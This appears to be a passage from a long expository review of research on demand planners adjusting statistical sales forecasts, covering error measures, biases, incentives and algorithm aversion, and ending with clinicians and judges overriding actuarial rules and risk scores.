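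Simple counts avoid this problem, and they also favor downward adjustments. Actual sales fell below 66% of the forecasts that planners raised and 46% of those they lowered. Unbiased forecasts would be too high about half the time. So planners are worse at raising forecasts than at lowering them, though by less than the table of MAPEs suggests.

Fildes and Goodwin attribute wrong-sided adjustments to optimism about promotions and price cuts, rather than to planners expecting the right event in the wrong month. A promotion might lift sales in April instead of March, making the March adjustment wrong-sided even though the planner's information was good. If such mistiming were common, the next month's adjustment should usually be right. Fildes and colleagues found that 33% of the adjustments following a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, about the same as the overall rate. For upward adjustments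 the figure was 43%, higher than the overall rate. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that preventing half of the wrong-sided upward adjustments would improve accuracy by 7 points.

### Large and small adjustments

Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more. Fildes and colleagues split the adjustments at the median size for each company and direction, then checked how often planners had adjusted in the right direction. At the manufacturers, small upward adjustments were in the right direction 55% of the time and large ones 74%. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%.

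Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large adjustments feel risky because senior managers may notice if they go badly, so planners make them only with good reason, such as reliable news of a coming event. Small adjustments are often tinkering, or hedges by planners who don't fully trust their information. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and accept the later ones unchanged once they are tired.

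Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on small adjustments by restoring the baseline for the smallest half of the adjustments in the later part of each company's data. At the manufacturers, the MAPE rose from 29.8% to 36.0% for forecasts that planners had lowered, and from 42.5% to 45.1% for those they had raised. The median error of the raised forecasts improved slightly, from 21.7% to 20.0%, and that of the lowered ones hardly changed. The main argument against small adjustments is therefore the time they take.

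The bias in planners' final forecasts also grew with the size of the adjustment, which the average for large adjustments conceals. The more important planners thought their information was, the more they overweighted it. A planner who adds 400 units for a promotion is more likely to have the direction right than one who adds 20, but can also be wrong by far more.

### The retailer's safe stock levels

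At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin concluded that the forecasters were often setting safe stock levels, as in the first section's example, rather than predicting sales.

If so, the 83% may be a sign of success. A forecaster who accepts a one-in-six chance of running out should enter a number that exceeds sales five times in six, or about 83% of the time. That would be a low target in the consumer goods industry, where Fahimnia and colleagues have seen no service level below 85%. This explanation also fits the finding that about half of the retailer's upward adjustments were wrong-sided. If a baseline sits in the middle of the likely range, sales will fall below it half the time, however much the forecaster adds for safety.

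Setting safe stock levels doesn't explain everything the forecasters did. If they had been doing that for every product, they would have raised nearly all the baselines, but they left nine out of ten alone, and these were close to the middle of actual demand. The forecasts they lowered were almost unbiased. Perhaps they padded forecasts only for the products they worried about, and treated the rest as ordinary forecasts.

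The retailer also hadn't decided what chance of running out it could accept, or checked whether the adjustments left it with too much or too little stock. Its managers therefore couldn't tell whether a 65% error was a serious problem or a reasonable consequence of keeping shelves full. Other managers who saw the word "forecast" might also have taken these numbers for expected sales and planned accordingly. This part of the data is nearly useless for testing overrides, because nobody can measure the accuracy of an estimate without knowing what it was meant to estimate.

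### How the error measure changes the verdict

Even at the manufacturers, where planners said they were aiming for accuracy, whether upward adjustments improved the forecasts depends on how one averages the errors. The adjustments lowered the median percentage error from 20.2% to 17.6%, but raised the mean from 29.1% to 39.6% because some of the largest errors became much larger.

Davydenko and Fildes examined this conflict with a longer run of data from the household products manufacturer. They had 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 SKUs, covering March 2004 to July 2007. Planners had adjusted 69% of these forecasts, and 71% of the adjustments were upward. Again, the adjustments worsened the mean percentage error but improved the median.

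The mean and median percentage errors are both poor guides. The mean gives too much weight to months with low sales and omits months with no sales, because percentage error is undefined when sales are zero. The median doesn't depend on how large the worst half of the errors are. If a planner slightly improves most forecasts but makes a few much worse, the median can fall even though the company loses more from those few than it gains from the rest.

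Davydenko and Fildes prefer to divide each product's absolute error after adjustment by its absolute error before, then average these ratios across products. Both errors are in units of that product, so a single month of low sales can't inflate them. The average is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together instead of adding them.

An ordinary average of error ratios gives more weight to increases in error than to equivalent reductions. If a planner halves the error on one product and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like a 25% increase in error. The geometric mean multiplies the ratios and takes the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1, so halving and doubling cancel out.

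As the first section reported, the planners at this company reduced the error by 10% on this measure, although they raised MAPE by 9 points. This measure is the better one to use if each unit of error costs the company about the same, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If a few very large errors account for most of the cost, the company should use squared error, and the planners might look worse on it.

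Davydenko and Fildes point out that studies of adjustments have used different measures and different data, so some of the disagreement in the literature may have little to do with planners. One of their examples is Franses and Legerstee's research at a pharmaceutical company, where experts adjusted about 90% of the model's forecasts.

### Repairing the software

Large adjustments might also look good because planners often make them when the baseline looks badly wrong, and a badly wrong forecast is easy to improve without special knowledge. Suppose a promotion lifts monthly sales from 600 to 1,000 in March, and the software, which has no record of promotions, forecasts 800 for April. A planner who cuts this to 600 makes a large and successful downward adjustment, but a formula that skipped promotional months would have done just as well.

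This objection seems right for the retailer. Planners who lowered forecasts reduced the MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%, but using last week's sales as the forecast would have reduced it to 24.5% without any planners.

The manufacturers' results are harder to dismiss. The forecasts that planners lowered had a MAPE of 26.6% after adjustment, compared with 46.9% for the baselines and 41.4% for repeating last month's sales.

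Fildes and colleagues also fitted equations that allow a stricter test. The first predicts sales from the baseline and the adjustment, and the second adds the last period's sales and forecast error. If planners only react to recent sales, their adjustments should lose most of their weight in the second equation, which already includes those sales.

| Weight on the adjustment | Without recent sales | With recent sales |
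|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Retailer, upward | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Retailer, downward | 0.62 | 0.37 |

At the retailer, the downward adjustments lose about two fifths of their weight, and last week's sales get more weight than the software's own forecast. The manufacturers' adjustments keep most of their weight, which is good evidence that their planners had some private information beyond the latest sales figures. A better model might have captured much of what those planners knew, because the equations leave out promotion calendars, prices and weather, all of which companies can give a model.

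Adjustments in the same direction as the latest change in sales reduced the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 points after a fall, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that a special event had already begun to affect sales and continued to do so the next month. The same pattern would also appear if the software reacted too slowly to changes in sales and the planners corrected for the delay.

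None of the four companies had optimized its software's forecasting methods, and the records end in 2005, so planners today may start from much better baselines. Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, cites a forecasting competition based on Walmart's sales in which the top 50 entries all used machine learning. He works for Lokad, which sells supply chain software, and argues that firms should spend their money on the algorithm and let it run unattended. The competition can't show that algorithms should run unattended, because no planner with news about a promotion or a lost customer had the chance to adjust the winning forecasts. But a more accurate baseline does leave planners less room to improve it, and a mistaken adjustment does more harm.

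A disruption like the COVID-19 pandemic could mislead in the opposite direction. Models fitted to normal trading would have failed for many products at once, for a reason everyone could see, so planners' adjustments might look excellent without showing that planners can pick out the exceptions in an ordinary month. Very simple methods can also look good at such times. Doherty gives the example of shops rationing an essential item during a pandemic, which holds sales steady and makes last month's figure a hard forecast to beat.

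### Six studies together

Fildes and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using a common framework. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the SKUs. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones, and upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), an earlier article on six data sets, similarly reported that about half of individual adjusted forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the originals.

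By improving the forecasts for just over half of the products, the planners did better than random adjustments would have. Random adjustments are unrelated to the baseline's errors, so by the algebra in the first section they increase the mean squared error by the average squared adjustment. Over a long enough record, they would make the forecasts worse for almost every product. The planners in these studies must therefore have known something, but for nearly half of the products they knew too little, or used what they knew too badly, to make up for the errors they added.

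The results also varied greatly between data sets. Fahimnia and colleagues, who cite a 2023 version of the reanalysis, give ranges of 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias and 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added. They don't explain what these are percentages of, but they are most likely the shares of SKUs that improved, which would fit the overall figure of just over half. If so, adjustments improved accuracy for about one product in six in the worst data set and five in six in the best. A company can't learn much about its own planners from an average over such different cases.

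Smaller studies also disagree. Mathews and Diamantopoulos studied one company repeatedly between 1986 and 1992 and found that managers' revisions tended to improve accuracy, sometimes only marginally, but added bias. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, Trapero and others found that a manufacturer's adjustments for promotions could help but were often too large. By contrast, participants in an experiment by De Baets and Harvey forecast too little for promotions and too much for normal periods. Their promotion forecasts may have been low because no sales department was urging them to forecast more.

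In the reanalysis, Fildes and colleagues also found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information unavailable to the algorithm. Planners appeared instead to adjust in response to cues that were irrelevant or had little diagnostic value. In the 2023 version, which Doherty quotes, these cues include figures that the software displays, such as the previous forecast error and the previous adjustment.

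This weakens the usual defence of overrides, but it doesn't show that planners are wrong to adjust forecasts when they have real news. None of the six data sets includes the reasons for the adjustments, so the researchers inferred what the planners knew from the numbers. As with the clinicians, a few good exceptions could go unnoticed among many poor ones.

If forecasters recorded their reasons for each adjustment, someone could score the adjustments based on real news separately from the rest. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons. None of the four companies they observed did it effectively. Three had a notes feature in their software, but their forecasters couldn't use the notes to explain old adjustments.

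The four-company study also left out some likely broken-leg cases. Fildes and colleagues removed cases in which either forecast was zero, because they thought these came from special circumstances such as a product's withdrawal from the market. A planner who knows that the company will stop selling a shampoo next month can set its forecast to zero with very little risk of error. Removing such cases was reasonable in a study of routine forecasting, but the results may understate what planners contribute when they have this kind of information.

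Doherty objects more broadly that comparing errors before and after an adjustment reveals only "lucky/unlucky tweaks", because a forecast can improve for reasons unrelated to the planner's idea. He is right about any single adjustment. If marketing expects a new slogan to raise sales and sales do rise, the slogan may not be the cause. But luck alone would not move 79% of large downward adjustments in the right direction. A long record can distinguish skill from luck, even if it can't confirm that the planner's reasons were correct.

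### Correcting the adjustments

If planners misuse their information in a consistent way, a formula can correct for it. In the 2025 reanalysis, Fildes and colleagues found that debiasing the adjusted forecasts improved their performance.

The four-company study tested such a correction. It used roughly the first 80% of each company's records to estimate how much weight to give the baseline and the adjustment, separately for upward and downward adjustments, and then applied these weights to the remaining records. The table gives the MAPEs on these later records and shows where the benefit comes from.

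| | Baseline | Planner's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

The correction removes nearly all of the harm from the manufacturers' upward adjustments but leaves the forecasts no better than the baselines, except on median error, which is somewhat lower (18.9% compared with 21.0%). The downward adjustments needed little correction because the planners had already given their information about the right weight.

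The formula made the retailer's forecasts more accurate for both upward and downward adjustments. When its forecasters raised a forecast, they had entered something closer to a stock level, which the formula in effect converted back into an estimate of sales. The result was slightly more accurate than the software's own forecast, so even these adjustments contained a little information about demand.

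### From accuracy to profit

Companies want accurate forecasts to waste less stock and lose fewer sales. Doherty objects that greater accuracy doesn't always increase profit. A department's adjustments might improve the forecast but cost more in staff time than they save, or they might make it worse without losing the company any money.

An adjustment can make forecasts less accurate and still save money, as could have happened in the three months in the first section's table. The baseline was 600 each month, the planner entered 650, and sales were 580, 620 and 700. Her entries raised the average absolute error from 46.7 units to 50. Suppose the company stocks exactly the forecast quantity, loses £1 on each unsold unit and loses £4 of profit on each missed sale. With the baseline, it has 20 unsold units in the first month, then misses 20 sales in the second and 100 in the third, for a total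 cost of £500. With her forecasts, it has 70 unsold units in the first month and 30 in the second, then misses 50 sales in the third, for a total of £300. Her adjustments therefore save £200. If each unsold unit cost £4 and each missed sale £1, they would instead cost the company an extra £250.

Fahimnia and colleagues cite a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters said that forecasting too little costs more than forecasting too much. Some of the upward bias in the data may therefore be a sensible response to unequal costs. But most companies already hold extra stock to guard against shortages, and they calculate it on the assumption that the forecast is unbiased. If the planner also raises the forecast for safety, the company pays for the same protection twice. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first and allowing for costs afterwards.

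Some researchers also measure how adjustments affect stock. Fahimnia and colleagues report that Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan, using pharmaceutical data, found that adjustments improved accuracy and significantly affected stock and service levels. Measuring stock is especially useful for products with intermittent demand, which have no sales in many periods. Percentage errors can't be calculated for those periods, and Fildes and colleagues had excluded sales below 10 units from the four-company study.

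Forecast and sales data alone are not enough to measure profit. Researchers can run an experiment with profit as the outcome, as Kesavan and Kushwaha did with merchants at a car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). They can also simulate the decisions that follow from a forecast. *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement* does this to compare an integrative approach, which combines planners' judgment with the statistical model, and a restrictive approach, which limits that judgment. The researchers put the resulting forecasts into an optimization model that allocates stock to each point of sale. The integrative approach improved accuracy in every scenario they tested and earned more profit than the restrictive one.

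## Why do forecasters adjust when nothing exceptional is happening?

Planners at the food company in the four-company study changed about nine in ten forecasts. Facts as clear as a broken leg can't be that common, and people in experiments change statistical forecasts even when they have no information about upcoming events. Many of these changes happen because people misread the evidence. Others make sense for the planners because their company rewards or blames them for something other than accuracy.

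### Explaining random swings

A product's sales vary from month to month partly because of chance differences in when thousands of shoppers run out of it. Nobody can predict this variation, but people readily explain it afterwards. Fildes and Goodwin describe a planner who thinks sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase. Customers hadn't stocked up before the previous year's increase, but the planner attributes that to high interest rates and an uncertain outlook at the time.

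Such an explanation does harm because it affects the next forecast. A planner who believes customers stocked up in March thinks they should buy less in April, and so lowers April's baseline. If March's rise was random, April is an ordinary month and the planner has adjusted for an exception that doesn't exist. Fildes and Goodwin borrow another example from Nassim Taleb. After Saddam Hussein was captured in December 2003, the price of US Treasury bonds rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture.

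People also see patterns in pure noise. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) reviews evidence that people perceive links between successive values that are independent. People also add random variation to their forecasts to make them resemble the past. The best forecast for a series of independent values is a flat line at its average, which looks wrong beside a jagged sales history.

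### Overweighting the latest figure

When a series has no trend, people's forecasts tend to fall between its long-run average and its latest value. This can be sensible if the level of sales has moved, but it adds error if each month's sales are independent of the others.

Suppose monthly sales average 600 and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 40. Forecasting 600 every month gives a mean squared error of 40² = 1,600. A planner who averages 600 with the latest month's sales would enter 630 after sales of 660. These adjustments have a mean square of 20² = 400 and are uncorrelated with the baseline's errors, so b is zero and the mean squared error rises to 2,000.

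At the four companies, Fildes and Goodwin saw people in review meetings study the latest sales movements closely and often ignore earlier data. Forecasters at one company never fitted their statistical methods to data more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", a claim they apparently hadn't tested. Some companies' methods used only the last six months of data, which is too short a period to show a yearly seasonal pattern. Ignoring older data makes the baseline forecast worse, which gives planners a real reason to adjust it.

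Reacting to recent sales can help, as it did at the manufacturers. But forecasters go wrong when they give the latest figure too much weight for how random the series is.

### Changing good forecasts and ignoring useful ones

In *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) tested how people use a statistical forecast when promotions occasionally disturb a regular pattern. They varied the complexity of the pattern, the amount of noise, and how noticeable and predictive the information about each promotion was. They also varied whether participants saw a statistical forecast and how it was presented.

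In ordinary periods, a reliable statistical forecast needs no adjustment. When a promotion is planned, the forecast estimates sales without it, so a forecaster only has to estimate the increase and add it. The participants did nearly the reverse, changing the statistical forecasts when these were highly reliable and ignoring them when they would have been ideal starting points. Having a statistical forecast improved their accuracy in some conditions, but they used it far from optimally.

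According to the 2015 review by Fildes and colleagues, the participants instead looked for the most similar past promotion and based their forecast on its total sales. Suppose the last promotion raised sales from 400 to 600, and the baseline has since grown to 600. Copying the old total gives a forecast of 600, which includes no increase for the new promotion. Participants didn't copy past promotions in very noisy series, where those promotions were hard to identify.

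The experimental design may have encouraged people to neglect the statistical forecast. Participants saw it and then entered a forecast of their own, whereas planners usually start from the software's forecast and change it. In later experiments, participants who were asked to adjust the statistical forecast tended to stay too close to it.

### Reasons for and against a promotion

Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran those experiments and report them in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*. In the main experiment, management students played forecasters at a company that supplies supermarkets. Each forecast the sales of 12 products that were about to go on promotion, and the researchers analyzed 112 students' results.

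The screen showed 24 periods of sales, including one past promotion, and a baseline that did not account for promotions. It also showed up to four statements about the coming promotion. A favorable statement might be that the company was spending over £1m, double the usual amount, and an unfavorable one might be that focus groups disliked the packs. The students knew that promotions raised sales by 50% on average.

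None of the statements affected the simulated sales. The past promotion was also a poor guide, because it was one noisy example of an effect whose average the students already knew. A promotion added 80 to 120 units to a typical baseline of 200, but random variation with a standard deviation of 40 or 80 units could make it look like a failure or a great success. The students would have done well to add 50% every time.

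The participants' median adjustment was only 30%, and only a quarter of adjustments were above 50%. They probably didn't find the 50% figure implausible, since it was also their median guess before the experiment. They seem to have placed their forecasts between the baseline and the sales in the previous promotion, which produces forecasts that are too low on average.

The students weighed the statements against each other. Forecasts were about 10% lower with four unfavorable statements than with four favorable ones. Favorable statements had slightly more influence, so the forecasts weren't low because students paid too much attention to bad news. Even with equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable statements, forecasts were further from the 50% average than with no statements.

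A second experiment, with 30 executives, separated the two distractions by showing some participants only a past promotion and others only statements. The irrelevant information influenced both groups, although their adjustments were closer to 50% than the students' had been.

Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal argue that the students should have ignored the statements because they had no evidence of how much the factors described affect sales. This seems too strict for some of the statements. If a company doubles its spending on a promotion, it is reasonable to expect somewhat higher sales, and the students had no way of knowing that the simulation left this out. The practice round also explained why an earlier promotion had succeeded or failed, so the students may have thought such reasons mattered. The argument is much stronger for the past promotion, where the students preferred one example to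 a known average.

Incorrect claims about the future may mislead forecasters more when they come with supporting arguments, as they do in planning meetings. *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, 2016) describes a laboratory study by Remus, O'Connor and Griggs in which people heard rumors about future movements in a series without any supporting arguments. Incorrect rumors didn't necessarily mislead them.

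### Are people naturally optimistic about promotions?

Fildes and Goodwin attribute many upward adjustments to optimism. They describe it as an innate human bias and say that enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing reinforce it. They compare planners to managers of construction projects, which usually take longer and cost more than predicted.

The students' low forecasts are some evidence against the idea that people naturally expect too much of promotions. To induce wishful thinking, the researchers promised some students a reward if a promotion raised sales by more than 50%, but this had no significant effect on their forecasts. The reward was only an Amazon voucher for the best two forecasters in the group, which is a weak substitute for pressure from a boss who wants good news.

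Whether an adjustment is optimistic also depends on how much promotions raise sales. At a manufacturer that Trapero and colleagues studied, sales during promotions averaged only 8.7% above the baseline. A planner there who added 30%, the students' median, would have been much too optimistic. Some of the difference between laboratory and company results may therefore come from people choosing a plausible increase without checking it against past promotions.

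Social pressure probably also explains some of these adjustments. Müller found that German companies' sales forecasts were too pessimistic. The companies gave these forecasts anonymously to a research panel, so they had little reason to exaggerate their prospects. These forecasts weren't adjustments to statistical forecasts and covered more than promotions, so the comparison with planners is only suggestive.

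### Feeling in control and looking useful

People usually gain control over an activity through skill and effort, as when a musician practices and makes fewer mistakes. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners expect the same from adjusting forecasts and come to believe that they can predict random movements in demand. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. Each adjustment could also add to the sense of control and so encourage another.

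There is little direct evidence for this among planners. Petropoulos and colleagues found that adjusted forecasts at a pharmaceutical company were 2.1% less accurate overall than the baselines. They suggest that managers may have intervened to take control and ownership, but they didn't measure how much control the managers thought they had. The students in the promotion experiment rated their confidence in their adjusted forecasts at only 2.66 out of 5 on average, so people can depart from good information without feeling sure of themselves.

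Planners may also adjust a forecast to show that they have looked at it. Fildes and Goodwin compare the smallest changes to a calling card. If a planner approves 200 baselines unchanged, a manager may question whether the planner is needed. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal cite Önkal and Gönül as reporting that forecasting staff often adjust to signal that they care about the forecasts, to feel that they own them or to justify their jobs.

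Changing a forecast from 600 to 605 shows that someone has reviewed it. People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than a harmful failure to act, which should discourage planners from adjusting without good reason, but nobody is likely to get into trouble over five units. The students may have felt similar pressure to show that they had done the work. The researchers acknowledge that entering 50% for every product might have looked like a failure to engage with the task.

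### Repeating a large mistake

Planners have good reason to be more careful the month after an adjustment goes badly wrong. To see whether they are, Petropoulos and colleagues studied more than 18,000 monthly adjustments for 774 products at the pharmaceutical company. The operation involved 50 managers and 37 countries.

They divided each adjustment by the error in the baseline, a/e in the first section's notation. They called an adjustment a big loss if it more than doubled the absolute error, which happens when the ratio is below −1 or above 3. In the first section's example, raising the forecast from 600 to 650 is a big loss if sales are 580 but only an ordinary loss if they are 620.

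About a quarter of all adjustments were big losses. Of the adjustments made a month after a big loss, 33% were big losses too, compared with 23% of the others. Very large adjustments were also more common after a big loss, at 30% compared with 23%. Forecasts made after a big loss were on average 14% less accurate than the baselines, while the others were 1.7% more accurate.

After the error, planners became more likely to adjust in the opposite direction to the one it suggested, so someone who had just raised a forecast too far would often raise the next one as well. The researchers had expected planners to overreact to the error, so that someone who had forecast far too much would then forecast too little.

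Petropoulos and colleagues considered three innocent explanations:

- The planners may have been guarding against running out of medicines. This should produce steady, moderate increases, however, rather than occasional very large changes.
- They may have expected an unusual month to balance itself out, as gamblers do after a run of bad luck. But the baselines' errors weren't unusually large before big losses.
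- They may have known about a real event and got the month wrong. The baseline should then have missed badly when the event arrived, yet after two big losses in a row its average error was about 15% smaller than usual.

The researchers conclude that planners were persisting with bold changes based on unreliable or misread information.

The evidence that big losses changed anyone's behavior is weaker. By definition, a big loss is easier to incur when the baseline is nearly right, because even a modest adjustment can double a small error. Some products will have accurate baselines and planners who habitually make large adjustments, so they will have both big losses and large adjustments month after month. Pooling them with other products would create much of the observed pattern even if no planner reacted to a loss. The smaller baseline errors after two big losses fit this explanation. Either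 way, bad results didn't stop the planners from making large adjustments.

### Algorithm aversion

Planners might also override software because they don't trust it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

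No sales forecast is exactly right, so demand planners see their software make mistakes every month. The pharmaceutical planners kept making large adjustments after earlier ones had failed. Someone who drops a model after one bad month but excuses their own bad months will override the model too often, even if they correctly identify every mistake it makes.

Other experiments show people favoring algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

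These findings are compatible, because the experiments put people in different positions. Someone may prefer an algorithm to a stranger's opinion before seeing it fail, then prefer their own opinion after it makes a mistake. Planners are experienced, see the software's errors and compare its forecasts with their own judgment, so they are among the people most likely to resist it. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found that people were less willing to use the best available algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They would accept worse average accuracy for a better chance of a nearly perfect answer, which may make human judgment attractive for products with erratic sales.

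But changing a forecast doesn't prove aversion. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015) describe the students' behavior as aversion, although the students' main error was staying too close to the software's baseline. The students also rated the expected performance of the statistical forecasts 3 out of 5, so they hadn't dismissed them.

### When a biased forecast suits the planner

Unlike everyone described so far, some planners wouldn't gain from a more accurate forecast. Suppose a planner's boss complains four times as much about each unit of unmet demand as about each unit left over. Let F be the chance that demand falls below the planner's forecast. Raising the forecast by one unit then adds F to the expected blame for leftovers and removes 4(1 − F) from the expected blame for shortages. The planner minimizes expected blame by raising the forecast until these two amounts are equal, at F = 0.8.

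If sales follow a bell curve around 600 with a standard deviation of 40, the planner will enter about 634 every month. This raises the average absolute error from about 32 units to 43. The planner may know that sales will average 600, even though an analyst would see persistent optimism. Training in probability won't help; the boss would have to change which errors lead to complaints.

Incentives can also lower forecasts. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast wants a low one, while a product manager competing for stock and advertising wants a high one. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of 13 large manufacturers in which many forecasters faced different consequences for forecasting too much and too little. In an American survey they also cite, 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too little, but a British survey found no overall preference, so correcting for incentives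 doesn't always mean adjusting forecasts in the same direction.

Departments may also argue over a forecast because it determines who gets resources and whose target looks achievable. If senior managers have promised 10% growth, a baseline of 3% is unwelcome however accurate it is, and planners sometimes change forecasts to match the budget. In a study of product managers at one multinational, 92% of forecasters thought organizational politics influenced their forecasts. The study didn't establish whether politics raised or lowered them.

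Incentives and errors of judgment should produce somewhat different patterns of adjustment. A planner who fears shortages should adjust the same products in the same direction month after month, while one who reads meaning into random swings will adjust both up and down. But it's often impossible to tell from the forecasts alone whether a planner was optimistic or protecting their job. Incentives can't explain everything, because students with no sales target or boss to please also misused the information they had.

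### Why feedback seldom breaks the habit

Useless adjustments often appear to work, so planners can fail to learn from the sales figures they receive every month. Suppose the baseline forecast's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 40 units, and a planner adds or subtracts 20 units based on a coin toss. The adjustment improves the forecast whenever actual sales differ from the baseline by more than 10 units in the direction of the adjustment, which happens about 40% of the time. A planner who remembers only those months will feel skilled.

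People also tend to accept evidence for an outcome they want at face value and look for flaws in evidence against it. A planner can treat a good month as proof of the theory behind an adjustment and attribute a bad month to a temporary shock.

The software can draw attention to large errors rather than harmful adjustments. At the four companies, review meetings might look at a summary screen that highlighted large forecast errors. An adjustment that reduces an error from 200 units to 100 may still leave it highlighted, while one that increases an error from 5 to 30 may escape notice. The companies also kept poor records of the reasons for adjustments, which made learning harder because nobody could later check whether "customers are stocking up" had been a better guide than "the graph looks low".

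Clearer feedback doesn't always stop people from making unnecessary adjustments. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making them even though a display showed that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. However, some evidence suggests that forecasters learn. Franses found that more experienced forecasters at a pharmaceutical company made more accurate adjustments, though this could also happen if poor forecasters leave the job sooner. Petropoulos and colleagues cite work by Legerstee and Franses in which experts' forecasts became more accurate after the experts received explicit feedback on their performance.

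## Do judges, recruiters and clinicians override in the right cases?

The evidence so far suggests that they mostly don't. In experiments, people who could override an accurate rule did so too often and were less accurate than the rule. Field studies of recruiters and bail judges mostly show the same pattern. However, a small group of judges appears to outperform the algorithm, and in one randomized trial a judge did better than the risk score.

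### Giving people a rule they can ignore

Researchers can test overrides by giving people a rule of known accuracy and counting how often they improve on it. In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave expert judges a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis, based on patients' profiles on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. The rule was right 70% of the time, and every judge would have done better by always following it.

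In 1984 Leli and Filskov ran a similar test of neuropsychological diagnosis. Their rule correctly identified 83% of cases, compared with 68% and 75% for two groups of clinicians who saw its result.

These figures limit the share of the clinicians' reversals that can have been right. Suppose there were 100 cases, each needing a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the rule got 17 wrong. To finish with 75 right, the better group must have reversed eight more correct answers than wrong ones. Even if it reversed all 17 wrong answers, it also reversed 25 correct ones, so only 17 of its 42 reversals, or about 40%, were right. If it reversed fewer wrong answers, the share was lower.

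*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a baseball version of Goldberg's experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen. Participants tried to pick past winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Some of the experts may have remembered who won, in which case they lost more correct answers through their other departures from the rule than they gained from memory.

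People using a rule that is right 70% of the time may make this mistake because they know that 30% of the cases are exceptions and try to find them. Someone who reverses 30% of the rule's answers with no skill at choosing them will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

The same three researchers had concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The researchers added that clinicians who overrode less often might do better than the rule, but admitted that nobody had tested this properly. In 1993 they still called the number of contexts studied small.

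Goldberg's experiment also could not test the broken-leg exception. His judges saw the same test profiles that the rule used, so they could reverse its conclusions only by interpreting the same information differently. Court judges and recruiters learn things that the score leaves out, so courts and companies provide a fairer test.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts and companies, however, have incomplete records. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, interviewers rated prisoners' risk of future crime before recommending for or against parole, and the parole board followed the recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Dawes and colleagues summarize a study in which Carroll and colleagues followed the parolees for a year. About a quarter of them failed on parole. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above .06 with the outcomes, while a formula based on type of offense, number of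 convictions and breaches of prison rules had a correlation of .22.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviewers. The board paroled 84.7% of the prisoners, and nobody knows how the others would have behaved if released. If the interviewers correctly kept the most dangerous prisoners in prison, those successes are missing from the data.

Researchers see outcomes only for some decisions, which they call the selective labels problem. The invented example below shows how this affects a comparison between a bail judge and a formula. Each would release a different set of 80 from the same 100 defendants. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

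| Judge | Formula | Defendants | Cases of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Would release | 70 | 9 |
| Releases | Would detain | 10 | 3 |
| Detains | Would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Detains | Would detain | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The formula's rate depends on how many of the ten defendants in the third row, whom the judge kept in jail, would have misbehaved if released. It is 11% if none would have and 24% if all would have. It is lower than the judge's rate only if fewer than three would have.

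If we assume that these ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, we also assume that the judge had no private information about them, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption in a study of sentencing in Virginia.

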